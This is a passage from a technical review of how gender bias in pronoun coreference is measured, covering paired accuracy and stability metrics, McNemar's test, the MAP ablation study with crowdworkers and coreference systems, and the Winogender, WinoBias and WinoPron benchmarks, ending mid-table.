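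Winograd examples come in pairs with opposite answers, and pair accuracy counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right. In one example, a man can't lift his son because "he" is so heavy, and in the other, because "he" is so weak. Always picking the son gives an accuracy of 50% but a pair accuracy of zero, and guessing at random gives a pair accuracy of 25%.

*WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to testing bias in coreference systems. Its twin sentences share a pronoun but have different antecedents. It also scores each sentence with "he", "she", "they" and "xe", and gives credit only if the system is right with all four. A system that guessed would get all four right about 6% of the time. MAP passages have no twins, so Abdou and colleagues' pair accuracy doesn't apply to them. The nearest equivalent is the share of passages a reader gets right both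 before and after an edit.

Stability is the share of edited examples on which the answer stays the same, whether it is right or wrong. It can fall a long way while accuracy doesn't move. Suppose a reader answers 100 passages before and after an editor makes the pronouns neutral:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before the edit** | 65 | 15 |
| **Wrong before the edit** | 15 | 5 |

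Accuracy is 80% both times. But 30 answers changed, so stability is 70%. (In a two-choice task, a reader who is wrong both times has given the same answer twice.)

Gender cues could easily produce this pattern, because a cue that helps with some passages can mislead in others. If a passage mentions a surgeon and a nurse, and "she" refers to the surgeon, a reader who expects nurses to be women picks the nurse. When "she" becomes "they", the reader may use sentence structure instead and answer correctly. In other passages, the same edit removes a cue that led the reader to the right answer. If the gains and losses balance, accuracy stays the same and the reader seems to ignore gender, even though gender decided 30 of the answers.

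Changes like this do cancel out in practice. XLNet, a language model that Abdou and colleagues tested, changed about 15% of its answers after one edit, but its score only went from 64.56% to 64.31%. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and smaller, compressed copies of them. The two scores were identical in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 the copy got a different set of questions right.

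Reporting both accuracy and stability lets readers work out how many answers became wrong and how many became right. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the changes this way for image classifiers in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*. The fall in accuracy is the number of newly wrong answers minus the number of newly right ones. In a two-choice task, the number of changed answers is the sum of the two. So if accuracy falls by 10 points and 30 out of 100 answers change, 20 became wrong and 10 became right.

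Some answers change for reasons other than the edit. A person who guesses on 20 passages will change about 10 of those answers on a second attempt, even if the text is the same. Kübler and colleagues note that the same language model can also respond differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests it is processing. Researchers therefore need a baseline for stability, which they can get by giving the same unedited passages twice.

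Researchers can also use the changed answers to test whether a fall in accuracy could be due to chance. In the invented title example, 10 answers became wrong and none became right. If deleting titles made no difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Ten coins all land the same way up about twice in a thousand tries, so the fall is unlikely to be luck. A researcher who ignored the pairing would compare 900 right out of 1,000 with 890 out of 1,000, as if they came from two unrelated sets of passages. A difference at least that large would turn up by chance about 47% of the time, so the researcher would dismiss a real effect.

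McNemar's test (1947) works on this principle. If *b* answers became wrong and *c* became right, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). In the title example it is 10, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. Passages the reader got right both times or wrong both times don't enter the formula. Kübler and colleagues calculate that for a typical comparison of two language models, treating the scores as unrelated overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

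Cao and Daumé's charts show accuracy on each version of the text with its own 95% interval. Two of those intervals can overlap even when a paired test would find a clear difference, so overlap alone doesn't show that a cue has no effect.

McNemar's test can detect only a change in accuracy. In the most extreme case Singh found where the scores were identical, a compressed model newly failed 34 of 198 questions and newly passed another 34. The test correctly gives no evidence that accuracy changed, although the model's results changed on about a third of the questions.

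## What human readers do when gender cues are hidden

Cao and Daumé gave the edited MAP passages to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers often hire these workers to label the text used to train language systems, so their answers show both how some readers use gender and what kind of judgments go into the labels.

### Who took part and what they did

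Cao and Daumé recruited workers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States because many people there speak English natively. Each worker had more than 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 80%. Workers earned $1 for ten passages, which took seven minutes on average, or about $8.57 an hour. They spent an average of 42 seconds on each passage, enough time to read a short one twice but not to puzzle over it.

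For each passage, the workers chose which of two names the pronoun referred to. They also said whether they were "definitely" sure, "probably" sure or "unsure".

Cao and Daumé also asked the workers whether they recognised any of the people or the situation. They add that such knowledge doesn't determine the answer. Every US president so far has gone by "he", but readers of a novel would easily accept one who goes by "she" or "they". The published results don't separate the workers who recognised someone from those who didn't, so we can't tell how much this knowledge helped.

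The instructions told workers to expect singular "they" and neopronouns, and gave examples of each. Without this notice, some workers might have taken "xey" for a typo. But the notice may also have made workers think about pronouns more than usual and hesitate to guess a person's gender from a name. In that case the experiment would understate how much they normally rely on gender.

### Accuracy in each condition

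Cao and Daumé plot the accuracies in a chart and describe the pattern in words, without quoting percentages:

| Version | Compared with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral pronouns | Original text | significantly lower |
| Hidden names | Original text | significantly lower |
| Neutral nouns | Original text | no significant difference |
| No titles | Original text | no significant difference |
| Fully ablated text | Neutral pronouns | about the same |
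| Pronouns only | Pronouns and names | no significant difference |
| Pronouns only | Pronouns and nouns | no significant difference |

Cao and Daumé conclude from the drop in accuracy with neutral pronouns that gender inferences matter most to readers, "especially social gender stereotypes". The drop is good evidence that readers use gender, although part of it may come from trouble reading the new pronouns. It is weaker evidence about stereotypes, because a neutral pronoun also makes the other gender cues useless. Cao and Daumé don't separately discuss the difference between the pronoun-only text and the fully ablated text, a comparison meant to isolate stereotypes.

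Names were the other significant cue. Replacing a name removes more than gender, but the effect of hiding names probably comes mostly from gender. Workers did about as well on the fully ablated text, which has random names and neutral pronouns, as on the text with neutral pronouns and the original names. If they had needed the original names for reasons unrelated to gender, they should have been less accurate on the fully ablated text.

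Cao and Daumé use the same comparison to suggest, more broadly, that no other linguistic gender cue affects readers' decisions once the pronouns carry no gender. That may be nearly true on average, but it is too strong a claim about every passage, since a phrase like "their brother" can still help readers decide.

Because many passages lack gendered nouns and nearly all lack titles, the results don't show that readers ignore "Mrs." when they see it.

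Cao and Daumé compared the pronoun-only text with two versions, one that adds back names and one that adds back gendered nouns. They write that accuracy drops "when removing gender cues", that the differences aren't significant, and that they didn't expect the drop. Taken literally, this means workers did slightly worse without names or nouns, which is hardly surprising. Their surprise would make more sense if workers had done slightly worse *with* them. Cao's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Effective and Inclusive AI* (2024), repeats the sentence unchanged, so the direction of the difference remains unclear.

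Removing names from the original text had a significant effect, but adding them to the pronoun-only text didn't. This is puzzling because, if the cues in a passage can substitute for one another, names should help most when readers have little else to go on. Chance is one possible explanation, since two effects of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

The workers' certainty rose and fell with their accuracy, and Cao and Daumé take this to mean that people have a reasonable sense of when they are unsure. The pattern holds for averages across versions of the text, so a reader may still be "definitely" sure of a wrong guess in a particular passage.

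Cao and Daumé also warn that their edits probably exaggerate the effect of missing gender cues. Someone who writes "John and Mary visited her mother" may be counting on readers to connect "her" with Mary. If the two people were called H. Martinez and R. Modi, the same writer would probably have written "Modi's mother", but the edited passage keeps the pronoun. The drops in readers' performance are therefore a rough upper limit on how much worse readers would do if writers had no gender cues to use.

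### Why one match can be enough

Ackerman's Broad Matching Criterion helps to explain these results. Under this rule, a pronoun and its antecedent need to match on only one level of mentally represented gender. Ackerman arrived at it by loosening stricter rules, such as one requiring a pronoun always to match the gender in the antecedent's meaning. That requirement would make "the cowgirl left his lasso in the kitchen" unacceptable in every context. The sentence sounds odd if the scene is a farmhouse, where "his" may come across as deliberate misgendering, but fine if it is a Halloween party, because the reader can picture a man in a costume. The wording is the same, so the difference must come from what the reader believes about the person. Cao therefore counts a person's occupation and the surrounding context among the levels on which a match can occur.

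The rule fits the MAP results. Hiding gendered nouns made no significant difference while names could still match the pronoun, but making the pronouns neutral did. Gendered nouns are rare, which could also explain why hiding them made no significant difference.

The criterion determines which candidates are possible, but a reader still has to choose among them. Suppose a text says that John is a nurse and Mary is a surgeon, and then uses "her". Mary matches through her name, and John matches through the stereotype about nurses. Most readers would presumably choose Mary, which would mean that names count for more than jobs. An ablation can help measure how much each cue counts, and Cao and Daumé describe their study as a way to find out which properties of gender are most salient to readers.

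### What happens before the answer

Accuracy records only a reader's final choice. Psychologists have used eye tracking and brain recordings to study what happens in the first second.

Arnold, Eisenband and colleagues (2000), in *The Rapid Use of Gender Information*, tracked people's eye movements as they looked at a picture of two familiar cartoon characters and listened to a description of it. In one example, Donald is bringing mail to either Mickey or Minnie, and the next sentence says that "he" is carrying an umbrella. The pronoun's gender identifies Donald only if the other character is Minnie. Gender affected the listeners' eye movements about 200 milliseconds after the pronoun ended. Listeners used the order in which the characters were mentioned just as quickly, so they don't wait for other clues to fail before using gender.

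Stereotypes also affect readers quickly. Cao and Daumé cite an experiment by Osterhout, Bersick and McLaughlin (1997), who recorded electrical activity from people's scalps as they read sentences containing words like "himself" and "herself". Some clashed with the definition of the earlier noun, as "himself" does with "mother", and others only with a stereotype, as "himself" does with "nurse". Both produced a P600, a positive wave that grammatical errors also tend to produce, around 600 milliseconds after the word. The wave was larger for clashes with a definition, but clashes with a stereotype produced it even when the readers judged the sentence acceptable. People can therefore react to a stereotype without letting it decide their answer, and a test that counts only right answers will miss that reaction.

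When a pronoun's gender clashes with that of a possible antecedent, whether readers slow down depends partly on grammar. In "The surgeon remembered about Jonathan's picture of him", readers slow down if the pronoun clashes with the stereotype about surgeons. Changing the gender of the name before "picture" has little effect on reading time, even though the name is closer to the pronoun. This fits Cao and Daumé's suggestion that readers of the fully ablated text rely on sentence structure.

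Neutral pronouns can also cause difficulties. People find "them" less natural when a noun suggests a gender more strongly, so it seems less natural for a mechanic than for a cyclist, and least natural for a spokeswoman. By the same reasoning, "they" should be harder to connect with Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt than with M. Booth. If this difficulty had often led the MAP workers to choose the wrong person, hiding the names in the neutral-pronoun text should have raised their accuracy. It didn't, so the difficulty may slow readers down more than it changes their answers.

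### How guesses become labels

People's guesses matter to coreference systems because human answers become training data. Suppose an annotator reads "John and Mary visited her mother" in a text where John goes by "she", and marks Mary as the antecedent. A system trained on many such labels will learn to match pronouns to names in the same way. If similar annotators labeled the test set, the system will get credit for this mistake, while a system that correctly chose John would lose a point. For this reason, Cao and Daumé warn against treating annotators' judgments as the truth.

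Written instructions for annotators do little to prevent the problem. Cao examined thirteen English coreference datasets and found no guidelines that told annotators what information to use when a pronoun was ambiguous. Seven sets of guidelines contained relevant examples, which used "he" 37 times, "she" nine times and "they" seven times. None of the examples used "they" for a specific person or included a neopronoun.

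Annotators often disagree, too. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* describes 1,024 passages in which three people independently marked coreference. They agreed only about 60–65% of the time, and less often on passages where automatic systems also disagreed. A dataset that keeps just one answer per pronoun hides these disagreements. One alternative is to record several answers for ambiguous pronouns, so that a system isn't trained on one reader's guess as if it were fact.

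The MAP experiment shows that annotators use gender cues, but not how often this makes their labels wrong. Accuracy fell when the cues were hidden, so the cues had led annotators to the right person more often than to the wrong one. The harm comes from the cases where the cues lead to the wrong person, and average accuracy on Wikipedia passages about people who go by "he" or "she" gives little information about those cases.

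Cao and Daumé say their result confirms earlier findings that human-labelled data contains stereotype bias. However, they report that people reliably solved the sentences in Winogender, the 2018 test built around occupations, while systems made stereotyped errors. Readers may well ignore a stereotype when the rest of the sentence points clearly to someone else. The MAP edits can't test this, because they remove gender cues instead of setting them against other evidence.

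### Whom the crowdworkers represent

The workers are a reasonable stand-in for the people who label many language datasets, but some datasets use trained annotators who follow detailed rules. For example, the OntoNotes rules leave out "you" when it means people in general, whereas crowdworkers have linked every such "you" in a passage as if it referred to one person.

The annotators are also a poor sample of English readers as a whole. Cao and Daumé selected them by country and work record, not by age, gender or familiarity with neopronouns. Living in Canada or New Zealand doesn't guarantee that someone speaks English as a first language or knows which Indian names usually belong to men. Cao and Daumé say that researchers who use other groups need to consider how the annotators' backgrounds affect their answers, and point to a similar finding about people who label hate speech.

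People who use "xey" or "ze" every day would be an especially useful comparison group. They would lose the same gender cue as other readers when "she" became "xey", but they would already know the new word. If their accuracy fell less than other readers' did, unfamiliar pronouns would probably explain part of the fall among the MAP workers.

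## What coreference systems do when gender cues are hidden

Cao and Daumé also ran five freely available coreference systems on the edited MAP passages. The systems date from 2010 to 2017, so the results apply to an earlier generation of software, but no later study has run as many on MAP.

### Five systems from 2010 to 2017

Stanford University released three of the systems. The others came from Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2).

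| System | Year | How it chooses an antecedent |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford deterministic | 2010 | Applies handwritten rules, with help from a dictionary of gender and number |
| Stanford statistical | 2015 | Learns from labelled text how much weight to give clues that its designers chose |
| Stanford neural | 2016 | Ranks the possible antecedents with a neural network that learned from rewards for good decisions |
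| Hugging Face | 2017 | Uses a neural network built on spaCy, a language-processing toolkit |
| AI2 | 2017 | Uses a single "end-to-end" neural network to find the expressions and link them |

The deterministic system looks up a name's gender, while an end-to-end system has to learn it from examples. *Improving Generalization in Coreference Resolution via Adversarial Training* (Subramanian and Roth, 2019) describes how an end-to-end system works. The network computes a list of numbers for each stretch of words in a passage, based on the words and their context. It uses these numbers to calculate how likely the stretch is to refer to something and how well each earlier stretch would fit as its antecedent, then picks the best fit. No step deals specifically with gender, but if "Rebekah" and "she" often refer to the same person in the training text, the network can learn to link them.

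All five systems scored significantly below the human readers. Their scores mostly followed the human pattern and fell sharply when the pronouns became neutral, which Cao and Daumé take as evidence that the systems rely heavily on gender. Hugging Face's system and Stanford's neural system had similar scores and beat the others on most versions. The deterministic system also did significantly worse when random initials and surnames replaced the names. As with the human results, Cao and Daumé show the scores in a chart and don't give percentages.

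They also give an example of systems linking a pronoun by gender against the rules of grammar. Given a text in which Tom and Mary are at home and "Tom regards herself in the mirror", Hugging Face's system and Stanford's deterministic one both linked "herself" to Mary, though English grammar requires it to refer to Tom.

But lost gender information may not explain the whole fall with neutral pronouns. Two of the five systems never recognised a neopronoun as a pronoun, so they couldn't have linked "xey" to anyone. A coreference system can also leave a pronoun unlinked, which a person answering a two-choice question can't do.

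*The KNOWREF Coreference Corpus* (Emami, Trichelair and colleagues, 2018) counts unlinked pronouns separately from wrong answers. Its test set, KnowRef, consists of sentences with two names and a pronoun. An end-to-end system made no decision on 42% of them, chose correctly on 35% and chose wrongly on 23%. Its overall score was therefore below the 50% expected from guessing, but it was right on 60% of the sentences it decided. Stanford's deterministic system made no decision on only 12%. It was right on 45% of all the sentences and 52% of those it decided. Which system scores higher therefore depends on whether undecided sentences are counted.

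Cao and Daumé report a single accuracy score for each system on each version of the text, so readers can't tell whether hiding the cues made a system leave more pronouns unlinked or link more of them to the wrong person.

A later experiment on MAP suggests that unlinked pronouns were a problem. Uppunda and colleagues gave an end-to-end system extra training on documents in which they had made all of one person's pronouns neutral. The system then did at least as well as before on every version of MAP. The largest improvements, which they put at 30%, came on the neutral-pronoun text and the original text.

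Training with neutral pronouns should help on the neutral-pronoun text. The large improvement on the original passages, where the pronoun in question is always "he" or "she", is more surprising. One explanation is that the system had been leaving many pronouns unlinked and the training made it more likely to link them. Results on a separate collection of documents, many of them about non-binary people, support this. There, the same training raised recall (roughly, the share of true links the system found) from 34.0% to 43.8%. Precision, the share of its links that were correct, barely changed, from 39.9% to 40.5%.

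### How a name becomes a gender

The deterministic system's trouble with hidden names probably comes from its dictionary, a list of pronoun counts that Shane Bergsma and Dekang Lin published in 2006. Cao and Daumé checked this same list against non-binary people on Wikipedia. Bergsma and Lin counted only the types of pronoun-name links that were usually correct. "Bill Clinton" has 8,150 links to "he", 70 to "she", 42 to "it" and 82 to "they". These four columns are labeled male, female, neuter and plural, which equates pronouns with gender.

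According to Emami and colleagues, the deterministic system uses the counts to score each candidate for each column. If the pronoun is "his", the system tends to choose the candidate with the higher masculine score. When "M. Booth" replaces "Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt", the system loses the first name, the most useful part to look up.

These scores can determine the answer even when both candidates have the same gender. Emami and colleagues built KnowRef so that both names match the pronoun. In one sentence they collected, Warren tries to apologize to Rose, "but she refuses to accept". They changed Warren to Wanda, so the reader has to work out from the meaning that "she" is Rose.

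Then they exchanged the two names in each sentence to see whether the systems' answers changed. In "Alex tells Paulo, but he does not believe him", "he" refers to Paulo. After the exchange, it refers to Alex. The deterministic system chose the same name both times in every sentence, which suggests it was comparing the names' scores and ignoring the rest of the sentence. Matching the candidates by gender, as GAP also does, doesn't prevent this. Two men's names can still have different masculine scores, and the system will prefer the name with the higher score.

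The other existing systems changed their answers between 62% and 78% of the time. Emami and colleagues call this measure consistency and conclude that these systems partly use context. But a system that always picked the first name in the sentence would get a perfect consistency score without using context. Stanford's statistical system changed its answer 76% of the time, yet its accuracy on the sentences it decided was 50%, no better than guessing, compared with 92% for people.

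Training can make a system depend less on particular names. Emami and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on KnowRef sentences alone and then on the same sentences plus copies with the names swapped. Adding the copies raised BERT's accuracy from 61% to 71% and its consistency from 69% to 89%.

Exchanging names in the training text can't fix a more basic problem with name lists, which is that people with the same name can use different pronouns. In their check of the list, Cao and Daumé rarely found a person's full name and usually had to rely on the first name alone. The table covers the four largest groups, with their percentages converted into numbers of people:

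| Pronoun the person uses | People | Listed as "he" | Listed as "she" | Listed as "it" | Listed as "they" | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 22 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| he | 14 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| they | 41 | 16 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| ze | 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The list failed for 18 of the 36 people who go by "she" or "he". It lacked six of their names and gave the other 12 people, a third of the 36, the wrong pronoun.

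Cao and Daumé conclude that the list essentially always misgenders people who use other pronouns. That is slightly too strong for the 41 people who go by "they". The list gave a wrong pronoun for 34 of them, had no entry for five and matched two. Even the two matches may be accidental, since "they" in ordinary text usually refers to a group. The list has no column for "ze", so it could avoid misgendering the nine people who go by that pronoun only by giving no answer, but it gave a wrong pronoun for all nine.

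### What else a name carries

Systems can also use information in names besides gender. A system trained on news may have learned to connect Lyndon Johnson with the word "president", and it can't use that connection when his name is replaced with "T. Schneider".

The familiarity of names also matters. Cao and Daumé cite research in which systems for finding names in text did badly on documents from outside the United States, largely because the names were unfamiliar. They expect the same of coreference systems. In MAP, a random surname may be more or less familiar to a system than the original.

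Hiding a name could even help a system. Some systems link expressions that share a word, as "Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt" and "Lyndon B. Johnson" do. Replacing these names with "M. Booth" and "T. Schneider" removes that source of confusion.

One way to separate gender from the other information a name carries is to replace the name with another of the same gender. Subramanian and Roth did this with OntoNotes, where about 34% of the relevant names of people and places in the test documents also appeared in the training documents. They replaced names in the test documents with ones that were not in the training documents. In one example, Dirk Van Dongen became Vendemiaire Van Korewdit, and the system then linked "he" to somebody else.

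The change lowered the system's overall F1 score only slightly, from 72.96 to 71.84. But that score covers every group of expressions in the documents, and only about a quarter of those groups are names of people and places, so the loss on the affected groups was probably several times larger.

To keep gender constant, Subramanian and Roth also had to decide each person's gender. They used a list of first names that gave the proportion of men for each one, and any "he" or "she" in the text. If the first word of a full name wasn't on the list and the text never used "she" for the person, they counted the person as male. So a test that controls for gender can contain the same kind of guess as the systems it examines.

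*What's in a Name?* (2020) reports a much larger effect from same-gender replacements. The experiment used 210 OntoNotes documents and tried 50 random replacement names in each. It scored a BERT-based system only on the groups that contained the changed name:

| Names in the documents | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original names | 76.47 |
| Worst replacement for each document | 60.91 |
| Best replacement for each document | 87.85 |

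Picking the best and worst of 50 replacements exaggerates the difference that a typical change of name would make. Still, a gap of 27 points is large when every replacement has the same gender as the original. The output stayed the same with all the replacements in only 13% of the documents. In one document, changing Chris Hill to Sam Rusnock caused the system to treat him and Newt Gingrich as the same person. This sensitivity to names doesn't extend to every task that uses BERT. A BERT model that answered questions about a text scored 82.0 before similar changes and 81.9 after them.

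These results make the deterministic system's drop in accuracy on MAP harder to interpret. The dictionary gives good reason to think gender was involved, but some of the drop may come from other properties of the names. Cao and Daumé didn't include a control version that replaced each name with another full name of the same gender, such as Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt with Carol Booth and Lyndon B. Johnson with Peter Schneider. Any change in accuracy from the original to that version would come from things other than gender, and any further drop with "M. Booth" and "T. Schneider" would come mostly from gender.

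### Switching gender and replacing names

Abdou and colleagues edited the 285 Winograd puzzles. One edit switches the gender of the names and pronouns, so Sid and Mark become Lucy and Emma. Another replaces a noun with a synonym, or a name with another of the same gender, so Sid and Mark become John and Jad.

The table gives each model's stability, the share of answers that didn't change. RoBERTa is a later model based on BERT's design. Each human answer is the majority vote of three crowdworkers.

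| | Gender switched | Same-gender name or synonym |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88% | 68% |
| XLNet | 66% | 71% |
| RoBERTa | 61% | 69% |
| RoBERTa with extra training on similar puzzles | 97% | 96% |
| People | 93% | 96% |

Switching gender changed fewer of BERT's answers than replacing one man's name with another's, and only four to eight percentage points more of XLNet's and RoBERTa's. If gender were the main influence on the models' answers, switching it should have changed many more. The comparison is rough because the two edits don't cover the same puzzles and the name replacement also changes nouns.

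The three models without extra training changed about three in ten answers even after an edit that kept gender the same. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 70% to 58% after this edit, while people's fell from 98% to 96%. A researcher who only switched gender might have attributed changed answers to gender alone, when the models are sensitive to names and wording in general.

The same models were also unstable when singular nouns became plural. In general, changes to individual words affected them more than changes to sentence structure did. People were least stable when an edit made the sentence passive or added a relative clause, though even then they kept 91% of their answers. Extra training on about 40,000 similar puzzles made RoBERTa about as stable as people, so this kind of model doesn't have to be unstable.

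### Language models in 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have run MAP on language models from 2025 or 2026, or tested them by hiding names and gendered nouns separately. Newer results exist for other pronoun tests.

*Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compares six existing models with versions that the company DeepSeek trained further, mostly on worked solutions to maths, code and logic problems. Gautam tested them on six datasets, including GAP, WinoPron and a larger version of KnowRef. The further training improved accuracy by an average of 31% relative to the original models. On datasets with a guessing baseline, however, most models still did only slightly better than guessing. The models came out in 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do.

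Gautam didn't compare passages with and without their gender cues, so the scores don't show how much the models relied on gender. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes used sentence structure to reach an answer and sometimes used gender stereotypes. Gautam warns that reasoning that looks plausible to a person can differ from what a model relies on.

*ProText* (2026) comes closer to MAP's comparison of different cues, although it measures whether models assign genders to people, not whether they find the right antecedent. Its 640 short texts are built around names, titles, jobs and family terms, and each uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. Models almost never misgendered people when the text used "he" or "she", but often assigned a gender when it used "they" or no pronoun. They did this most often with titles and family terms and least often with jobs.

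*ProText* gives another reason to think that the rarity of titles and gendered nouns in MAP hid their influence. It also suggests why jobs had the least effect on newer models. Most existing tests of gender bias use jobs, and developers may have worked to reduce the bias those tests measure. A model could therefore do well on a test about nurses and surgeons and still guess people's genders from other words.

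## Swapping gender cues instead of hiding them

Researchers who test for gender bias with sentences about jobs usually swap the gender cue instead of hiding it. They change "he" to "she", keep the rest of the sentence the same, and check whether the system still picks the same person.

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, introduced a set of such sentences called Winogender. In one of them, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", where "she" is the paramedic. A paired version ends "even though she was already dead", which makes "she" the passenger. Both sentences also come with "he" and "they", and the right answer is the same for every pronoun. If a system picks the paramedic for "he" and the passenger for "she" in the same sentence, the pronoun's gender has changed its answer, even though gender gives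 no information about who is meant.

The set covers 60 occupations with two sentence templates each. Each template is filled with three different pronouns, and the other person is called either something specific, such as "the passenger", or just "someone", which makes 720 sentences. Ten crowdworkers judged who the pronoun referred to in each sentence, and 94.9% of their answers matched the intended ones. The majority vote matched on all but two sentences, both with "they".

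Rudinger and colleagues then ran three coreference systems on the set:

| System | "He" and "she" versions resolved differently | "He" linked to the job | "She" linked to the job | "They" linked to the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based (Stanford, 2011) | 68% | 72% | 29% | 1% |
| Statistical (2013) | 28% | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| Neural (2016) | 13% | 87% | 80% | 36% |

The person with the job is the right answer half the time, so a perfect system would score 50% in each of the last three columns. The neural system changed its answer least often, but largely because it chose the person with the job however the sentence ended. Its accuracy on "he" and "she" sentences ranged from 37% to 51%, depending on the pronoun and on whether the stereotype matched the right answer. A system that ignores most of the sentence can therefore get a low bias score.

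The systems' choices correlated with the share of women in each job, at between 0.31 and 0.55. They correlated more strongly with Bergsma and Lin's list of pronoun counts, especially in the rule-based system, at 0.87. Women made up 38.5% of managers in the United States, but only about 5% of the mentions of "manager" in the list were female, and none of the three systems linked "she" to a manager. Because a system has to choose one person or the other, it can turn a modest imbalance in the data into an absolute one.

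### Two jobs in one sentence

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias. Its 3,160 sentences each mention two people by their jobs, one from a list of mostly male occupations and one from a list of mostly female ones. A sentence is pro-stereotypical if the pronoun's gender matches the majority in the job of the person it refers to, and anti-stereotypical if it doesn't. The lists come from US labour statistics, and some of the jobs are hardly stereotyped, since 48% of salespeople and 52% of editors were women.

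The sentences come in two types. Type 1 sentences require knowledge of the world, for example to work out who "did not like the design" after a developer argued with a designer. In type 2 sentences, grammar is enough to identify who the pronoun refers to. In "The developer argued with the designer and slapped her in the face", "her" must refer to the designer, because a pronoun referring to the developer would be "herself".

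These are the F1 scores on the half of WinoBias that the researchers used for development:

| System | Type 1, pro | Type 1, anti | Type 2, pro | Type 2, anti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 76.7 | 37.5 | 50.5 | 29.2 |
| Statistical | 66.7 | 56.0 | 73.0 | 57.4 |
| End-to-end neural | 76.0 | 49.4 | 88.7 | 75.2 |

The average gap is 21.1 points. For the neural system, it is about half as large when grammar settles the answer.

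Zhao and colleagues traced part of the problem to OntoNotes, the text the two trainable systems learned from. Over 80% of the people called "he" or "she" in it are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. So the researchers made a second copy of the training text with the genders reversed. Crowdworkers rewrote gendered phrases for the opposite gender, and the researchers turned these edits into rules, such as replacing "mother" with "father".

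Names were harder to swap because "John" has no opposite. To swap the other cues, the researchers had to hide every name behind a code, so that "John went to his house" could become "E1 went to her house".

They trained the neural system on both copies and also gave it word representations with weaker gender associations. The gap fell from 26.6 to 1.1 points on type 1 and from 13.5 to 2.1 on type 2, while the score on ordinary OntoNotes text fell only from 67.7 to 66.3. But the new training spread the system's errors more evenly without making it much better at finding the right person. On type 1, the pro-stereotypical score fell by 12 points and the anti-stereotypical score rose by 13, so the average rose only from 62.7 to 63.4.

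Hiding the names accounts for most of the small loss on OntoNotes. The neural system scored 66.4 when only the names were coded. This result isn't directly comparable with the MAP experiment, where hiding names appeared to hurt some systems more. The neural system was trained on coded names and could learn to use other clues, while the systems in the MAP experiment were trained on ordinary names and the replacements appeared only in the test.

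### Why the two tests can disagree

Zhao and colleagues also reversed the genders in ordinary OntoNotes documents and tested the systems on them. The neural system's score fell from 66.4 to 65.9, and the statistical system's fell from 61.3 to 60.3. They conclude that systems often ignore biased gender cues when they have enough other evidence.

Reversing every gender cue in a text keeps the matches between them. For example, "Mr. Hashimoto and Mrs. Iwu visited her mother" becomes "Mrs. Hashimoto and Mr. Iwu visited his father", and a system that only matches titles to pronouns will choose Iwu both times. An unchanged score therefore shows only that the system handles men and women about equally well, not how much it uses gender. A researcher could find that out by deleting the titles or making the pronoun neutral.

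A system that associates no job with either gender could still match pronouns to names and titles whenever possible, and otherwise rely on the meaning of the sentence. It would pass the swap test on Winogender perfectly, giving the same answers for "he" and "she", because words like "paramedic" and "passenger" have no gender cue to match. On MAP, hiding the gender cues would sharply reduce its accuracy.

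Comparing accuracy with and without gendered pronouns can miss a bias that swapping them reveals. Suppose a system links "he" and "they" to the person with the job and "she" to the other person, whatever the sentence says. Replacing "he" with "she" changes every answer it gives on Winogender. But the person with the job is the right answer half the time, so the system's accuracy is 50% with all three pronouns. A researcher who replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and looked only at accuracy would find no effect of gender.

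Swapping gender cues tests whether a system treats "he" and "she" differently for the same role, while hiding them tests how much gender information of any kind helps the system. A job-based swap covers only a few of the ways a system could treat genders unequally. Rudinger and colleagues warn that Winogender can demonstrate bias in a system but can't prove its absence.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines 16 reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Six showed no measurable gender bias on Winogender, but three of those six significantly preferred stereotyped sentences about gender on another test, StereoSet.

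### What WinoPron repaired

Winogender also had faults of its own, which Gautam and colleagues set out to correct in WinoPron.

The biggest fault in Winogender was an imbalance in pronoun forms. Of the 120 templates, 89 use the subject form ("he", "she"), 27 the possessive ("his", "her") and only four the object form ("him", "her"). The results therefore mostly show how systems handle subject pronouns, and four templates are too few to show whether systems handle "him" differently from "he".

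Some twin sentences also weren't parallel. In one pair, a counselor discloses to a patient that "he" has a professional duty to report certain issues, and the patient discloses to the counselor that "he" has a history of substance abuse. The pronoun refers to the subject in both sentences, so a system that always picks the subject gets both right without using the ending. In the new version, both sentences begin "The counselor told the patient that", so always picking the subject gets only one right. Another 17% of the templates needed different verb forms for "they", as in "he was" and "they were", so comparing pronouns also meant comparing verb forms.

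WinoPron has 120 templates for each of the three forms. With "he", "she", "they" and "xe", that makes 1,440 sentences. An annotator who hadn't written any of them judged that 98.2% had one clear and correct answer.

All nine models that Gautam and colleagues tested scored lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, by an average of 10 F1 points. The table shows four of them. LingMess and CAW-coref are dedicated coreference systems, SpanBERT is a relative of BERT with extra coreference training, and FLAN-T5 is a language model trained to follow instructions. The last four columns give the percentage of WinoPron sentences each system got right.

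| Model | Winogender F1 | WinoPron F1 | he | she | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 85.5 | 64.4 | 79 | 75 | 59 | 4 |
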